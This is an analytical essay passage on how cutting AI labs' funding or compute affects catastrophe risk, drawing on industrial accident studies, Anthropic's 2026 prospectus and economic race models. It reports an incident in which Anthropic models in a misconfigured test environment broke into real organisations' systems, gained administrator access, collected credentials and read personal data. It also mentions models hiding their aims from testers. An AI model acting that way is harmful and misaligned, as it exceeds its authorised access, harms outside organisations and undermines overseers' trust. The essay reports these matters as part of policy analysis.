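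Pressure to reach a target may affect safety more than wealth or poverty does. *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*, from BYU News, describes Madsen's research on 133 US airlines between 1990 and 2007. The airlines were safest when their results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. For each 10 percent that an airline's profit differed from its goal, in either direction, an accident was 7 percent less likely. The Pump Handle, a public health blog, reports a similar pattern in workplace injuries from a 2017 study by Caskey and Ozel. Companies that barely met analysts' profit forecasts had more injuries than those that clearly beat or missed them. Managers have more reason to cut safety spending when a small saving would reach the target than when they have already missed it by a wide margin.

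If labs behave like mines, the effect of a cut on safety depends heavily on who makes it. When customers leave, a lab has less money, but its chips are also less busy, so a week of extra testing costs it less revenue. When investors leave, the lab has less money and just as much reason to hurry. When a supplier takes back chips, the remaining ones become more valuable for training and sales, so safety researchers face more competition for them. A customer boycott should therefore harm safety less than a refusal to invest, though it may make the lab more desperate to catch up with rivals.

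### How AI differs from mining and flying

The airlines in Rose's sample each averaged 1.35 accidents a year. An airline that spent too little on maintenance would soon find out, and so would its insurers and passengers. Nobody has yet seen a catastrophe caused by a powerful, misaligned AI system, and there may be no chance to learn from the first. A lab that skipped an important test could go on for years believing the test had been unnecessary.

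Accidents are also costly for the companies that have them. Cohn and Wardlaw found that a company's value was about 6 percent lower for each standard deviation increase in its injury rate. An AI catastrophe would also destroy the lab, but most of the harm would fall on other people, and the lab could pay for only a tiny part of it. Self-interest therefore protects safety work against the worst AI risks less than it protects airline maintenance. This suggests that labs may cut safety work more when money is short than the industrial studies imply.

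Another difference may make a shortage of money less harmful to safety at an AI lab than at a factory. Factory managers know many ways to prevent injuries. For instance, they can replace steel lifting cable with synthetic cable, which recoils less when it breaks, and a company that can't afford the new cable loses a known benefit. Alignment researchers do not yet know which of their projects would make a powerful system safe. If much of the work a lab drops would have failed anyway, *q* may rise by less than the size of the cut suggests. But nobody can tell in advance which projects will fail, so a lab that cuts half of its projects might lose the one that would have worked.

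### OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its compute

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to research how to control AI systems much more capable than people. It promised this research 20 percent of the compute it had secured up to then, to be used over four years. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after both team leaders had left.

The sources who told *Fortune* about the refused requests for chips also said that the team's compute never came close to the promised fifth. In a 2024 letter, OpenAI described the promise as a commitment to AI safety in general, not to that one team. The outside evidence on what the team received comes from anonymous sources, so it is not conclusive, but OpenAI's description does not contradict the claim that the team struggled to get chips.

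Even if OpenAI had kept its promise in full, the safety share of its compute would have shrunk, because the promise was for a fifth of a fixed amount and the lab's total was rising quickly. Suppose the compute secured by July 2023 was 100 units. A fifth of this is 20 units, or 5 a year for four years. If the lab used 50 units in the first year and doubled its use every year, those 5 units would be 10 percent of its compute in the first year and just over 1 percent in the fourth.

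This episode does not show that a cut would make things worse, though opponents of cutting sometimes cite it as evidence that safety teams lose out when resources are scarce. Chips were scarce, but OpenAI was growing, and it had so many profitable uses for each chip that giving chips to safety research looked like giving up a lot of profit. A lab in that position will always feel short of compute, however much it has. If feeling short is enough to make managers neglect safety, they will do so before a cut as well as after it.

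It weakens a common argument against cutting a lab's resources, that more money means more safety work. OpenAI had a very good year in 2023, so we can't tell from that year whether it would have treated the team worse with less money.

### Pauses and accidents at the rich labs of 2026

In 2026 the leading labs stopped some of their work even though it cost them money. OpenAI was losing money when it halted research jobs and held back its largest training run after the Hugging Face break-in. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* contrasts Anthropic's small operating profit in the second quarter with deepening losses at OpenAI. A lab can pause work without making a profit as long as investors have given it enough money to keep operating.

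Anthropic also had accidents. The prospectus it filed on 26 October, before selling shares on the stock market, describes tests run in another company's environment. The instructions prohibited internet access, but the environment allowed it by mistake. According to The Indian Express (2026), four Anthropic models then got into real organisations' systems without permission, in exercises that lasted between 10 and 34 hours. One model gained administrator access, collected passwords and other credentials, changed settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic says it found no evidence that the models were deliberately evading oversight or working together.

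In response, Anthropic suspended some hacking tests and some of its riskier training environments. It also moved about 150 engineers to strengthen its safeguards, less than 3 percent of the roughly 5,300 employees Zvi finds in the prospectus. Separately, it delayed the first stage of training for an advanced new model by more than a month while it improved protection against theft. That delay served Anthropic's commercial interest as well as the public's, since a stolen model would be worth a lot to competitors. The pauses do not seem to have hurt the business badly. Revenue in the July to September quarter was $16.8 billion, 45 percent more than in the previous quarter, though Zvi considers this growth slow by Anthropic's standards.

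So wealthy labs can afford to stop for a while, and they sometimes do. But the most serious publicly known AI incidents also happened at these labs. The incidents don't show that wealth makes labs careless, because rich labs have the models most capable of breaking into things and run far more tests in which a model might try. Rich labs may also be better at noticing problems and more willing to admit them, while a poor lab may have a clean record only because nobody checks its logs. Rose faced the same difficulty with airlines, where a careful company might report more of its near misses than a careless one.

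The causes of the incidents are more informative than their number. An environment connected to the internet when it shouldn't be is an ordinary mistake, and Anthropic, with billions in the bank, could easily have afforded to check for it. More money would not obviously have prevented the mistake, but more time might have, or someone whose job was to look for faults in the setup. This supports the view that labs need attention and patience more urgently than money, at least at current levels of funding.

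Both labs also stopped after something had gone wrong in a way that outsiders could see. A break-in at another company is embarrassing, may be illegal and leaves evidence, whereas a model can learn to hide its aims without any such event. The pauses therefore show that managers will slow down somewhat when the danger is obvious and recent, which is easier than slowing down because of an argument about the future.

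### Whether a large fortune makes it easier to stop

Anthropic's prospectus gives a rough measure of one leading lab's financial slack. At the end of June 2026, the company held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, about $132 billion in total. That was most of the $141.1 billion it had raised since its founding. In the first half of the year, it had $16.3 billion in revenue and spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, about $1.5 billion a month.

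Anthropic can clearly afford to stop training for a month or two. Even wasting all its compute for a month would use up only about 1 percent of its reserves. A pause in training would waste much less, because customers would keep paying for existing models and researchers could use the idle chips for safety experiments. Anthropic has used some of this freedom to stop.

Anthropic's purchase commitments make a long stop look very different. It has committed to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft. These minimums total $269.4 billion, about twice its reserves, and The Indian Express reports that Anthropic owes most of this however little compute it uses. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* figure of $475 billion over the next decade, most of it under contracts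 that Anthropic cannot cancel. A *New York Times* count of $807 billion includes conditional deals that may never cost that much.

Spread evenly over ten years, the $475 billion in contracts comes to $47.5 billion a year. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its July to September level, it would take in about $67 billion a year, and the contracts would use around 70 percent of that before staff pay, compared with 55 percent for compute in the first half of 2026. This is a rough estimate because the real payments will not be even, but Anthropic can evidently pay for these contracts comfortably only if it keeps growing.

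Anthropic's customers could also leave quickly. About 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay based on how much they use Claude. Some large ones have promised a minimum, but others can use it less. If a rival released a much better model during a long pause, Anthropic could lose revenue within weeks and would still owe for the chips. In its prospectus, Anthropic says that releasing more capable models is essential to attracting customers, and warns that stronger safeguards can delay new models and weaken its competitive position.

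Some of its contracts are more flexible. Its agreements with SpaceX could cost up to $120.5 billion, but the 90-day exit applies once initial periods end in early 2027. A lab that rented all its chips on such terms could shrink without going bankrupt, and would have more slack than a lab of the same size with fixed contracts. However, its suppliers could also end the contracts at short notice.

The prospectus also contains an unusually clear example of a safety tax. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. On revenue of about $33 billion, that is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Anthropic keeps earning from these customers while it investigates them, so faster enforcement would cost it money. With $132 billion in reserve, it can afford to enforce its rules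 strictly. A lab struggling to meet a chip payment would be tempted to investigate more slowly.

Anthropic's founders have some protection from investors who might object to a pause. They will keep 50.1 percent of the votes after the share sale, and a separate trust meant to protect the company's mission can appoint most of the board. But Google and Amazon can demand payment for their chips no matter who controls the votes. Lenders can gain power over a company too. Loan contracts often contain covenants, which are promises such as keeping debt below a certain level, and a company that breaks one gives its lenders a say in how it is run. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that lenders push companies to cut costs after such a breach, which makes workplaces more dangerous for employees. Anthropic is far from breaking a covenant, though Zvi notes that its bonds are rated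 one notch below investment grade.

Once Anthropic is on the stock market, it will also face analysts' quarterly forecasts, the kind of target that Caskey and Ozel linked to injuries. Mint reports that people familiar with the sale expect a valuation between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion, at least 22 times annual revenue at the latest quarter's rate. Investors who pay that much are counting on rapid growth. The founders could outvote them, but many employees' savings would depend on the share price, and a lab that disappointed its investors could find it harder to raise money later.

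Anthropic might still choose to stop if the danger were great enough. Its prospectus is meant to sell shares as well as list risks, so its lawyers have good reasons to make the company sound both ambitious and normal. Zvi thinks the prospectus plays down how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety. He also concludes from it that Anthropic won't slow frontier development on its own, and he wants the whole industry to slow down together. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* highlights a more worrying admission that if AI systems start building their successors, new models might arrive too quickly for Anthropic to test them and put safeguards in place. More money would not solve that problem unless Anthropic used it to slow down.

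Plentiful capital therefore makes a short pause easier, but the contracts that labs sign with it make a long one harder. A cut is likely to do the most good before a lab signs those contracts. If investors refuse a lab $50 billion before it orders the chips, the lab ends up smaller but has no extra bills to pay. If the money disappears after the lab has signed, it still owes for the chips and has to cut spending elsewhere, possibly on its safety team.

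## Less compute overall, or less for capability research only

The case for cutting a lab's resources works only if a cut lowers capability more than it lowers safety. That may depend more on which work loses compute than on how much the lab loses. A lab might lose half its chips and halve every team's compute. Or it might keep all its chips and move half of those used for capability research to the safety team. Both changes slow capability research by about the same amount, but the first leaves safety researchers with half the compute they had, and the second gives them several times more. Economists have modelled both the size of a lab's compute budget and how the lab divides it.

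### What happens when compute costs more

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study size by asking what labs do when the price of compute changes. In their model, labs compete for one prize. Each lab buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning is its share of all the labs' performance added together. If a disaster happens, nobody gets the prize and every lab pays a penalty. Two equations describe what a lab gets for its compute:

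p = B × Xp^β

s = A × Xs^α × p^(−θ)

Here p is the lab's performance (not the probability *p* used earlier) and Xp is the compute it spends on performance. B measures how productive the lab is, and β how quickly performance grows with compute. If β is 0.5, doubling Xp raises performance by about 41 percent. Xs, A and α are the safety equivalents of Xp, B and β. s is the odds that the lab does not cause a disaster. Odds of 10 mean that a safe outcome is ten times as likely as a disaster, a probability of about 91 percent.

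The remaining symbol, θ, measures the safety tax. When performance rises by 1 percent, the odds of a safe outcome fall by about θ percent unless the lab spends more on safety. If better systems were no harder to make safe, θ would be zero. It could even be negative. Jensen and colleagues suggest this might be the case for self-driving cars, because few people would buy one that drove well but was unsafe.

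Putting the first equation into the second gives:

s = (A / B^θ) × Xs^α × Xp^(−θβ)

Now multiply both kinds of compute by the same number, c. The safety compute multiplies s by c^α, and the performance compute multiplies it by c^(−θβ), so s changes by a factor of c^(α−θβ) overall. More compute makes the lab safer if α is greater than θβ, and less safe if α is smaller. This is why, when labs are identical, dearer compute raises safety exactly when θ exceeds α/β. (The introduction to the paper states the condition backwards, but the equations and the formal claim agree.)

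Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so α/β is 1, and a lab whose odds of avoiding disaster are 10 to 1 doubles all its compute. The extra safety work multiplies the odds by 1.41. If θ is 1.5, the extra performance divides them by 1.68, so the odds fall to 8.4 overall. If θ is 0.5, it divides them by only 1.19, so the odds rise to 11.9. If two such labs both double their compute and their risks are independent, the chance that neither causes a disaster falls from 83 percent to 80 percent in the first case and rises to 85 percent in the second.

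Cutting compute has the opposite effect. The risk of 0.12 in the earlier example means odds of about 7.3 to 1 against. Halving the lab's compute would lower that risk to about 0.10 if θ is 1.5 and raise it to about 0.14 if θ is 0.5.

If θ is high, a lab needs to devote a growing share of its compute to safety to stay equally safe as its systems improve. With β at 0.5, doubling performance takes four times as much performance compute. Staying equally safe then takes eight times as much safety compute if θ is 1.5, but only twice as much if θ is 0.5. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a plain-language summary of the model, Jensen concludes that more expensive compute is likely to improve safety if safety research will need an ever larger share of it.

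The model also shows that the premise about capability and safety is slightly off. In the example, halving compute reduces performance and the direct benefit of safety work by the same 29 percent. The cut can still lower the risk, because a weaker system needs less safety work. Whether it does depends on how quickly that need falls compared with how quickly the work itself shrinks.

### Cheaper compute for one lab

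Raising the price of compute for every lab is like taxing chips. A boycott or a lost chip contract affects one lab, so it is more like giving that lab's rivals a discount. Jensen and colleagues make three claims about discounts for a single lab.

First, a large enough discount can make the chance of a disaster as low as one likes, if a disaster would harm the labs beyond losing them the prize. If compute is almost free for one lab and expensive for the others, the others can barely compete, so the favoured lab no longer needs to chase performance and can put its cheap compute into safety. But unless θ is low, a small discount often raises the chance of a disaster, because the favoured lab buys more compute and improves its performance while the race stays close. The claim about large discounts also assumes a prize of fixed size. If labs valued better performance for its own sake, the favoured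 lab would have a reason to keep improving it after its rivals had fallen behind.

The second claim is about whether a modest discount should go to the leader or the laggard when two labs differ only in how well they turn compute into performance. If each lab can cause a disaster on its own, helping the laggard is better when θ is low, because both labs are willing to invest in safety and a wider gap would push the laggard to cut corners on safety. When θ is high enough, helping the leader is better, because a larger lead relieves the pressure on it. If only the winner of the race can cause a disaster, helping the leader is better whenever θ is above −1. Helping neither lab may be better still. In one set of examples, where the leader is twice as productive as the laggard and the favoured lab pays half price, both labs are safest with no discount when θ is very high.

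Third, helping the more safety-conscious lab is not always the better choice. Suppose one lab believes that safety is hard and its rival believes that it is easy. A discount does more good at the first lab if only the winner can cause a disaster and the two beliefs are far enough apart. If the beliefs are closer, or if either lab can cause a disaster, the discount may do more good at the rival.

Jensen and colleagues also consider a lab that differs from its rival only in expecting to lose more from a disaster. In many of their examples, the discount should go to the less worried rival, because it would sacrifice more safety than the worried lab if it fell behind. A donor who gives a little help to the lab that seems most responsible could therefore increase the risk. In the summary, Jensen finds price changes alone unpromising and prefers discounts for labs that pass a safety audit.

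Jensen and colleagues could not solve the model with algebra, so they computed each lab's best choice for many combinations of values and kept the claims that held in all of them. They call these claims robust observations rather than strict mathematical results. Compute is the only input, so the model cannot represent a lab that loses researchers but keeps its chips. Labs also cannot enter or leave the race, which matters a great deal for a cut large enough to put a lab out of business. The model does not include time, and every lab chooses only once, so a delay during which researchers learn something has no value in it.

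### What is known about the exponents

Applying the condition on θ to real labs would require estimates of all three exponents. The evidence is best for β. Jensen and colleagues cite several studies in which neural network performance rises with compute in roughly the way their equation assumes. For safety, they cite two studies, in which scores on some safety benchmarks followed the same kind of curve. In one, language models trained to be helpful and models trained to be harmless improved at similar rates as they grew larger.

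This is weak evidence about the systems that could cause a catastrophe. A model that reliably refuses to give dangerous instructions will score well for harmlessness, but the test was not designed to reveal whether the model hides its aims. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests that automated research may speed up capability more than safety, because safety is harder to measure. If AI systems try to hide their misbehaviour, researchers may not be able to tell whether they are making progress. α would then be low for the most important safety work, because a lab gains little from thousands of experiments whose results it cannot interpret.

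Jensen and colleagues try values of θ rather than estimating it, and it probably differs between kinds of safety. It may be close to zero or negative for following instructions, which customers pay for and which more capable models tend to do better. It is more likely to be positive for hidden aims, because a more capable system can deceive its testers better. Together with a low α, a positive θ for hidden aims gives some reason to think that less compute for every lab would reduce the risk of a powerful, misaligned system. But this is a judgement about the exponents' likely signs, and the condition depends on their sizes.

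### Halving the research budget and halving everything

In the model that Gan published in November 2026, a lab's total compute follows a fixed path, but how the lab divides it can vary. The lab starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and works towards AI that outperforms top human experts in every field. At full speed, it puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers, and finishes in 18 months.

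Halving the lab's capability research share adds only 4.1 months to the time it takes, rather than doubling it, for two reasons. Gan makes the pace of research proportional to the square root of research compute, so half the compute still gives 71 percent of the pace. The lab's total compute also doubles every six months, so a delayed lab has more chips when it reaches the later stages.

Because of the square root, research capacity doubles every 12 months rather than every six. By month t, the full-speed lab has accumulated research in proportion to 2^(t/12) − 1, which is 1.83 at month 18. The slower lab, working at 71 percent of the pace, matches that total when the expression reaches 1.83 / 0.71, or about 2.59. This happens at month 22.1, a delay of 4.1 months. If compute did not grow, the delay would be 7.5 months.

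Gan then adds danger, some of which builds up each month that a lab has a dangerous system, and some of which comes with each step up in capability, however long the step takes. Safety research reduces both kinds. A year of it at the 5 percent share cuts all later danger to about 36 percent of what it would have been. Gan assumes that half of what safety researchers learn needs no dedicated compute, since labs learn from studying the models they have already released. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Slowing down gives safety researchers longer to learn before each new level of capability, but labs also spend more months at each level.

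This table compares a cut to capability research alone with a cut to all compute, using different allocations in Gan's equations. The compute columns are percentages of what the lab would have had without a cut.

| Change | Capability research | Safety | Customers | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 5 | 45 | 75% |
| Half of research compute goes to safety | 25 | 30 | 45 | about 29% |
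| Half of research compute goes to customers | 25 | 5 | 70 | about 66% |
| Lab loses half of everything | 25 | 2.5 | 22.5 | about 75% |
| Lab loses half and drops safety compute | 25 | 0 | 25 | about 92% |

Only the first row comes from the paper. The last two rows apply Gan's learning formula to shares below 5 percent, where Gan does not use it. In all four changed cases the lab finishes at month 22.1, so the differences in risk among them come entirely from what happens to safety.

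When the lab loses half of all its compute, capability research is 29 percent slower at the start but only about 10 percent slower by the end, because the lab reaches the later stages with more chips. On average, capability research is about 19 percent slower and safety learning is 15 percent slower. The premise that capability suffers more than safety is therefore narrowly true in this case, but the risk hardly changes. The lab has four more months to learn about safety but learns more slowly, so it gains only a little safety knowledge, which barely makes up for the extra time it spends with dangerous systems. If the lab drops its safety compute altogether, as opponents of cuts fear, the same loss of chips makes a catastrophe much more likely.

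The fourth row depends on an assumption that is absent from Gan's main version of the model, where safety learning depends on the *share* of compute that goes to safety, whatever the total. In that version, a lab that lost half its chips but kept a 5 percent safety share would learn about safety as fast as before, and its risk would fall to 66 percent. That seems to overstate how much cuts reduce risk, since an experiment needs a certain number of chips rather than a certain percentage. Gan also tests versions in which safety research benefits from the growing stock of compute.

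### Taking compute from customers instead

Gan studies whether extra safety compute should come from capability research or from customers, and does not set out to study cuts to a lab's total compute. In the model, the regulator lets customers lose up to 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months. If all the extra safety compute comes from customers at a steady rate, safety's share of compute can rise from 5 to almost 15 percent without delaying capability, and the risk falls from 75 to 58 percent.

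Better timing lowers the risk further, to 51 percent. The lab starts with more than a third of its compute in safety and reduces this share in stages, returning to 5 percent halfway up the capability scale. Early safety research is worth more because it reduces all the danger still to come. It also takes less away from customers, since the lab has fewer chips and weaker models to offer them early on. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the same kind of plan lowers it to 14 percent.

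Taking compute from capability research reduces danger more than taking it from customers, because slower research gives safety knowledge more time to build up. In Gan's main example, the reduction is 25 percent larger for each percentage point moved. But slower research also makes customers wait longer for the finished system. If the lab can give customers its research chips as soon as it finishes, they lose a lot by waiting, and taking compute from them now hurts them less. Taking it from research is better for customers if they could not use the extra chips, since they then lose little by waiting. The two options hurt customers equally when the finished lab devotes 63.5 percent of its compute to them.

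Capability research is also the better source of extra safety compute when it takes up more than about 64 percent of all compute, because a small reduction then causes very little delay. Gan cites estimates that OpenAI spent about three quarters of its compute budget on research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025. Gan calculates from Anthropic's prospectus that at least 73 percent of the lab's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. On that figure, extra safety compute at Anthropic should come from capability research. But the 73 percent includes free users and the lab's internal use of its models, so the true research share could be below the 64 percent threshold.

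Allowing cuts to capability research as well makes little difference when the regulator asks for a small sacrifice. If customers had to give up 11.5 percent, it would lower the risk by less than one additional percentage point. If they had to give up 69 percent, the best plan that spared research would leave a risk of 30 percent. A plan that also slowed research would leave 21 percent, or less than 15 percent if customers could not use the freed chips.

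### How much the numbers depend on assumptions

This is a working paper, and its percentages are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which offered the numbers as illustrations and called them highly uncertain. Gan assumed the 50/5/45 split, the square roots and the division of danger into its two parts. Gan reports having used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the code, and having checked the results.

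The most important assumption is that safety research works. In the AI Futures Project's example, a strict system of risk assessment lowers the risk from 75 to 40 percent. Gan treats this as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start and sets the productivity of safety research to match. The model therefore can't be used to judge whether safety research is worth funding, because the research's effectiveness is an input. In the main example, if safety research were less than about 16 percent as productive as Gan assumes, slowing capability research would *raise* the risk, because the extra months of danger would add more risk than the research removed.

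That is a serious problem for the case for cutting, and just as serious for the case against it. Someone who thinks alignment research is close to useless at present should expect little from a delay, but should also worry little about a smaller safety team. They would need another reason to want a delay, such as time for governments to act.

Gan also assumes that the danger ends when the lab reaches its goal, perhaps because a highly capable AI that is still under control can help align its successors. In a version where the danger continues afterwards, one plan that takes compute from customers leaves a 99 percent chance of catastrophe. Finally, the model has only one lab, which obeys its regulator. It represents the threat from a rival as a fixed limit on delay, and the rival never responds.

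Despite these doubts, the order of the results holds whenever safety compute is productive enough to matter. A lab that moves compute from capability to safety does better than one that loses the same amount across all its work, and much better than one that drops safety work to protect its products.

### Proposals for minimum shares

If the split between safety and capability research matters this much, a government could regulate it directly, an idea supported by people who disagree about how dangerous AI is. Gan mentions a 2024 call by Bengio and co-authors for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Research and development takes up 55 percent of compute at Gan's imaginary lab, so a third of it would be about 18 percent of the lab's compute. If the extra 13 points all came from capability research, the lab would finish less than two months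 late and its safety learning would be nearly 50 percent faster. For comparison, Anthropic's figure for safety in a week in July was about 6 percent of research compute. Budgets include wages, though, so a lab with many safety researchers and few safety experiments could meet the target with much less compute.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals from 2026, goes much further. Labs would have to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that they publish, which leaves at most 5 percent for capability research. Labs would keep their revenue and chips, so the change would be almost entirely in how they divide their compute. The proposals would impose these minimums at about the point where AI fully automates software engineering, and would try out a safety minimum of 5 to 20 percent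 before then.

Under Gan's formula, cutting capability research from 50 to 5 percent of a lab's compute would lengthen the 18-month journey to about 33 months. The AI Futures Project expects some published safety research to advance capability too, by about as much as another 5 percent of compute would, which would bring the journey down to about 28 months. These delays are modest for such a severe restriction because the amount of compute used for capability research can still grow as the lab's total grows. If a lab's compute doubles every six months, 5 percent of it exceeds the original 50 percent after about 20 months.

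The AI Futures Project points out another drawback of constant shares: most of the delay comes early, while systems are still relatively weak. It would rather slow down late, when mistakes are more dangerous and more capable AI can help with alignment research. Gan's results instead favor early safety research and early cuts to capability research. They differ mainly because Gan assumes, in the baseline, that a month of safety research is equally productive at every level of capability. Productivity would have to more than triple over the period to reverse Gan's preference for early safety research, and even that might not be enough. The best timing therefore depends on how much alignment researchers need frontier models.

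A minimum safety share also leaves each lab free to rush capability research with the rest of its compute. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, models three competing labs. In that model, a compulsory 25 percent safety share lowers the risk from 75 to 54 percent. A shared limit on capability research, set at the level best for the three labs as a group, lowers the risk to 4 percent by stretching development from 18 months to 69. Both figures come from the same invented scenario, but they suggest that a safety minimum is a poor substitute for a limit on capability research.

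The AI Futures Project's favourite long-term option is to cap the risk itself, at perhaps 1 percent a month, as estimated by outside assessors. A lab could then choose how to divide its compute. But Gan (2026) argues in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that a government cannot promise both a cap on risk and a limit on delay unless it knows that safety research is productive enough. In Gan's scenario, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without safety research, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times within 30 months. At the productivity Gan assumes for a single lab, giving safety research 5 percent of the compute would halve the danger fewer than four times in that period.

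### Telling safety research from capability research

Any minimum for safety research gives labs a reason to relabel capability research as safety. A lab that had to reach 25 percent could count all its research on better scoring for reinforcement learning as safety. The AI Futures Project thinks most research will mix safety and capability, and that a regulator, who knows less than the lab, will find it very hard to separate them.

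It is easier to check whether a lab is using its compute to serve customers. Gan cites research suggesting that cloud companies can tell whether a job involves training a model or running one. One remaining loophole is that a lab could sell compute cheaply to another company, which would use it to generate training data and sell the data back. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid labs from buying AI-generated data from outside or training on their customers' data.

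For safety research, its solution is to make labs publish the code and results of everything they run on the reserved compute, so that nobody has to decide what counts as safety research and what counts as capability research. A lab that used this compute for capability research would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with every competitor, so it would have little reason to do so. The regulator would only need to check that the lab had published the work.

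But publication also discourages some useful safety research. The most informative experiments often involve a lab's latest model and its own training methods, which the lab will not want to reveal, so it might meet the requirement with studies of older, less relevant systems. The AI Futures Project would allow exceptions, such as for code that reveals a model's design, and would let researchers ask outside auditors for more exceptions. It would also start with a minimum of 5 percent, low enough to do little harm if labs spent all of it on capability, and raise it once the rules seemed to be working. Alternatively, labs could keep the research private while auditors checked that it concerned safety and estimated how much it would improve the labs' models.

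Gan's model gives a rough estimate of how well a regulator can do by fixing the shares in advance, without knowing how productive safety research will be. If that research does not advance capability, the regulator can come within 0.15 percentage points of the best fixed shares tested. If it does, the regulator may fall almost 6 points short, because development runs ahead of the plan and the lab could have done more safety work. For someone choosing fixed shares, it is therefore more important to find out whether safety research advances capability than exactly how productive it is.

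Labs do not yet keep the records this would require. Chan and colleagues expect labs to track their total compute carefully, but say they still need systems for sorting it by purpose, and suggest software that tags each job when a researcher submits it. Labs may also define the categories differently, which would make it hard to compare them against a common minimum. Because labs regard the figures as highly sensitive, Chan and colleagues recommend confidential reports to governments, perhaps with only industry-wide totals made public. The White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 provides for audits of safety controls, but Gan notes that it does not set aside any compute for safety research.

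The Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes a rule that would give labs incentives to move compute and staff out of the riskiest research only if automated AI research passed a threshold for severe risk. Labs could move these resources to safety research, other ways of protecting society, or new uses for existing AI. This postpones the burden until there is evidence of danger, but regulators would need a working method of classifying research by then.

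A minimum share for safety that regulators could enforce would also change the effect of a cut to the whole lab. Suppose a lab with a 25 percent minimum shrinks from 1,000 units of compute to 500. Its managers might prefer to drop safety work and protect the next model, but they would still have to use 125 units for safety. That would rule out the worst case in the table, in which the lab loses half its compute and all its safety work. Safety would still be guaranteed 125 fewer units than before the cut, and if testing each new model counts towards the minimum, the fixed amount of compute it needs would take up twice as large a share of the guaranteed units.

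## Cutting one lab while its rivals keep their resources

The case for cutting a lab's resources depends partly on nobody else taking its place. That is hardest to believe when only one lab loses resources, because its rivals may win its customers and rent the chips it gives up, or they may carry on as before and build a powerful system first.

Cutting one lab's resources can also lower its rank among its rivals. If a lab with 1,000 units of compute loses 300, it falls behind a rival with 800, even though its remaining 700 units may be more than any lab had a year earlier. If both labs lose 30 percent, their order stays the same.

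Unless it also changes how the labs behave, a cut to one lab's resources can delay the first powerful system only if that lab is in the lead, and by no more than the length of its lead. Suppose three labs are on course to build a powerful system in 18, 20 and 28 months, and a cut sets one of them back by four months. If the cut hits the leader, that lab finishes in month 22, but the second lab finishes in month 20, so the first system arrives only two months later. If the cut hits either of the other labs, the first system still arrives in month 18.

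Cutting one lab's resources may well change how it and its rivals behave. The weakened lab may take more risks to catch up. A leader with a weaker rival may relax and spend more on safety, or it may speed up to make sure it wins. If the weakened lab was the most careful one, a less careful lab may win in its place. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that a company which delays a release for extra testing may lose market share to a less cautious competitor. Most of the evidence on the size of these effects comes from economists' models of races.

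### A race in which less safety means more speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model *n* teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and its system works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" towards rivals. A team with an *e* of 0 therefore values a rival's success as much as its own, while a team with an *e* of 1 considers it as bad as a disaster.

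Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. A team can add at most 1 to its score by dropping all precautions, so when μ is high, capability matters more than risk-taking.

In one version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case its system is now more dangerous by ε. The team stops reducing safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

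s = μ / (e × n)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. If μ is 1 and *e* is 0.5, two teams take full precautions, three teams choose a safety of 0.67 and five teams choose 0.4. The chance of a disaster is then 0, 33 and 60 percent. If μ doubles, five teams choose 0.8 and the chance of a disaster is only 20 percent.

On this formula, a cut that closed one of three labs would make the race safer. But most cuts weaken a lab without closing it, and rivals usually hear about them. The version in which every team knows every other team's capability is therefore more useful here. In that version the most capable team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ:

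s = Δ / e

To overtake the leader, the second team would have to set its safety Δ below the leader's safety, *s*, so it would succeed with probability *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s* × (1 − *e*). The two are equal when *s* is Δ/*e*. If the leader's safety were any higher, the second team would rather take the risk and overtake it.

### The same cut at three labs

Take three labs with capabilities of 2.0, 1.8 and 1.0 and an enmity of 0.5, and suppose that one of them loses 0.1. (These numbers are invented, but the results follow from the formula.)

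| Lab that loses 0.1 | Leader's lead | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Leader's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 1.6 |
| Leader | 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% | 1.7 |
| Close second | 0.3 | 0.6 | 40% | 1.4 |
| Distant follower | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 1.6 |

Cutting the leader's resources makes a disaster more likely, because the leader gives up some safety to stay in front. The cut may not delay the system either. The leader loses 0.1 of capability but drops 0.2 of safety, so its score goes up. If a higher score means an earlier finish, the system arrives sooner. Even if the leader did finish later, *q* would have risen by a third, so *p* would have to fall by a quarter to keep the risk the same.

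Cutting the close second's resources has the opposite effect. The leader feels less pressure, so it takes more precautions and finishes with a lower score. Cutting the distant follower's resources has no effect, because the leader isn't worried about that lab.

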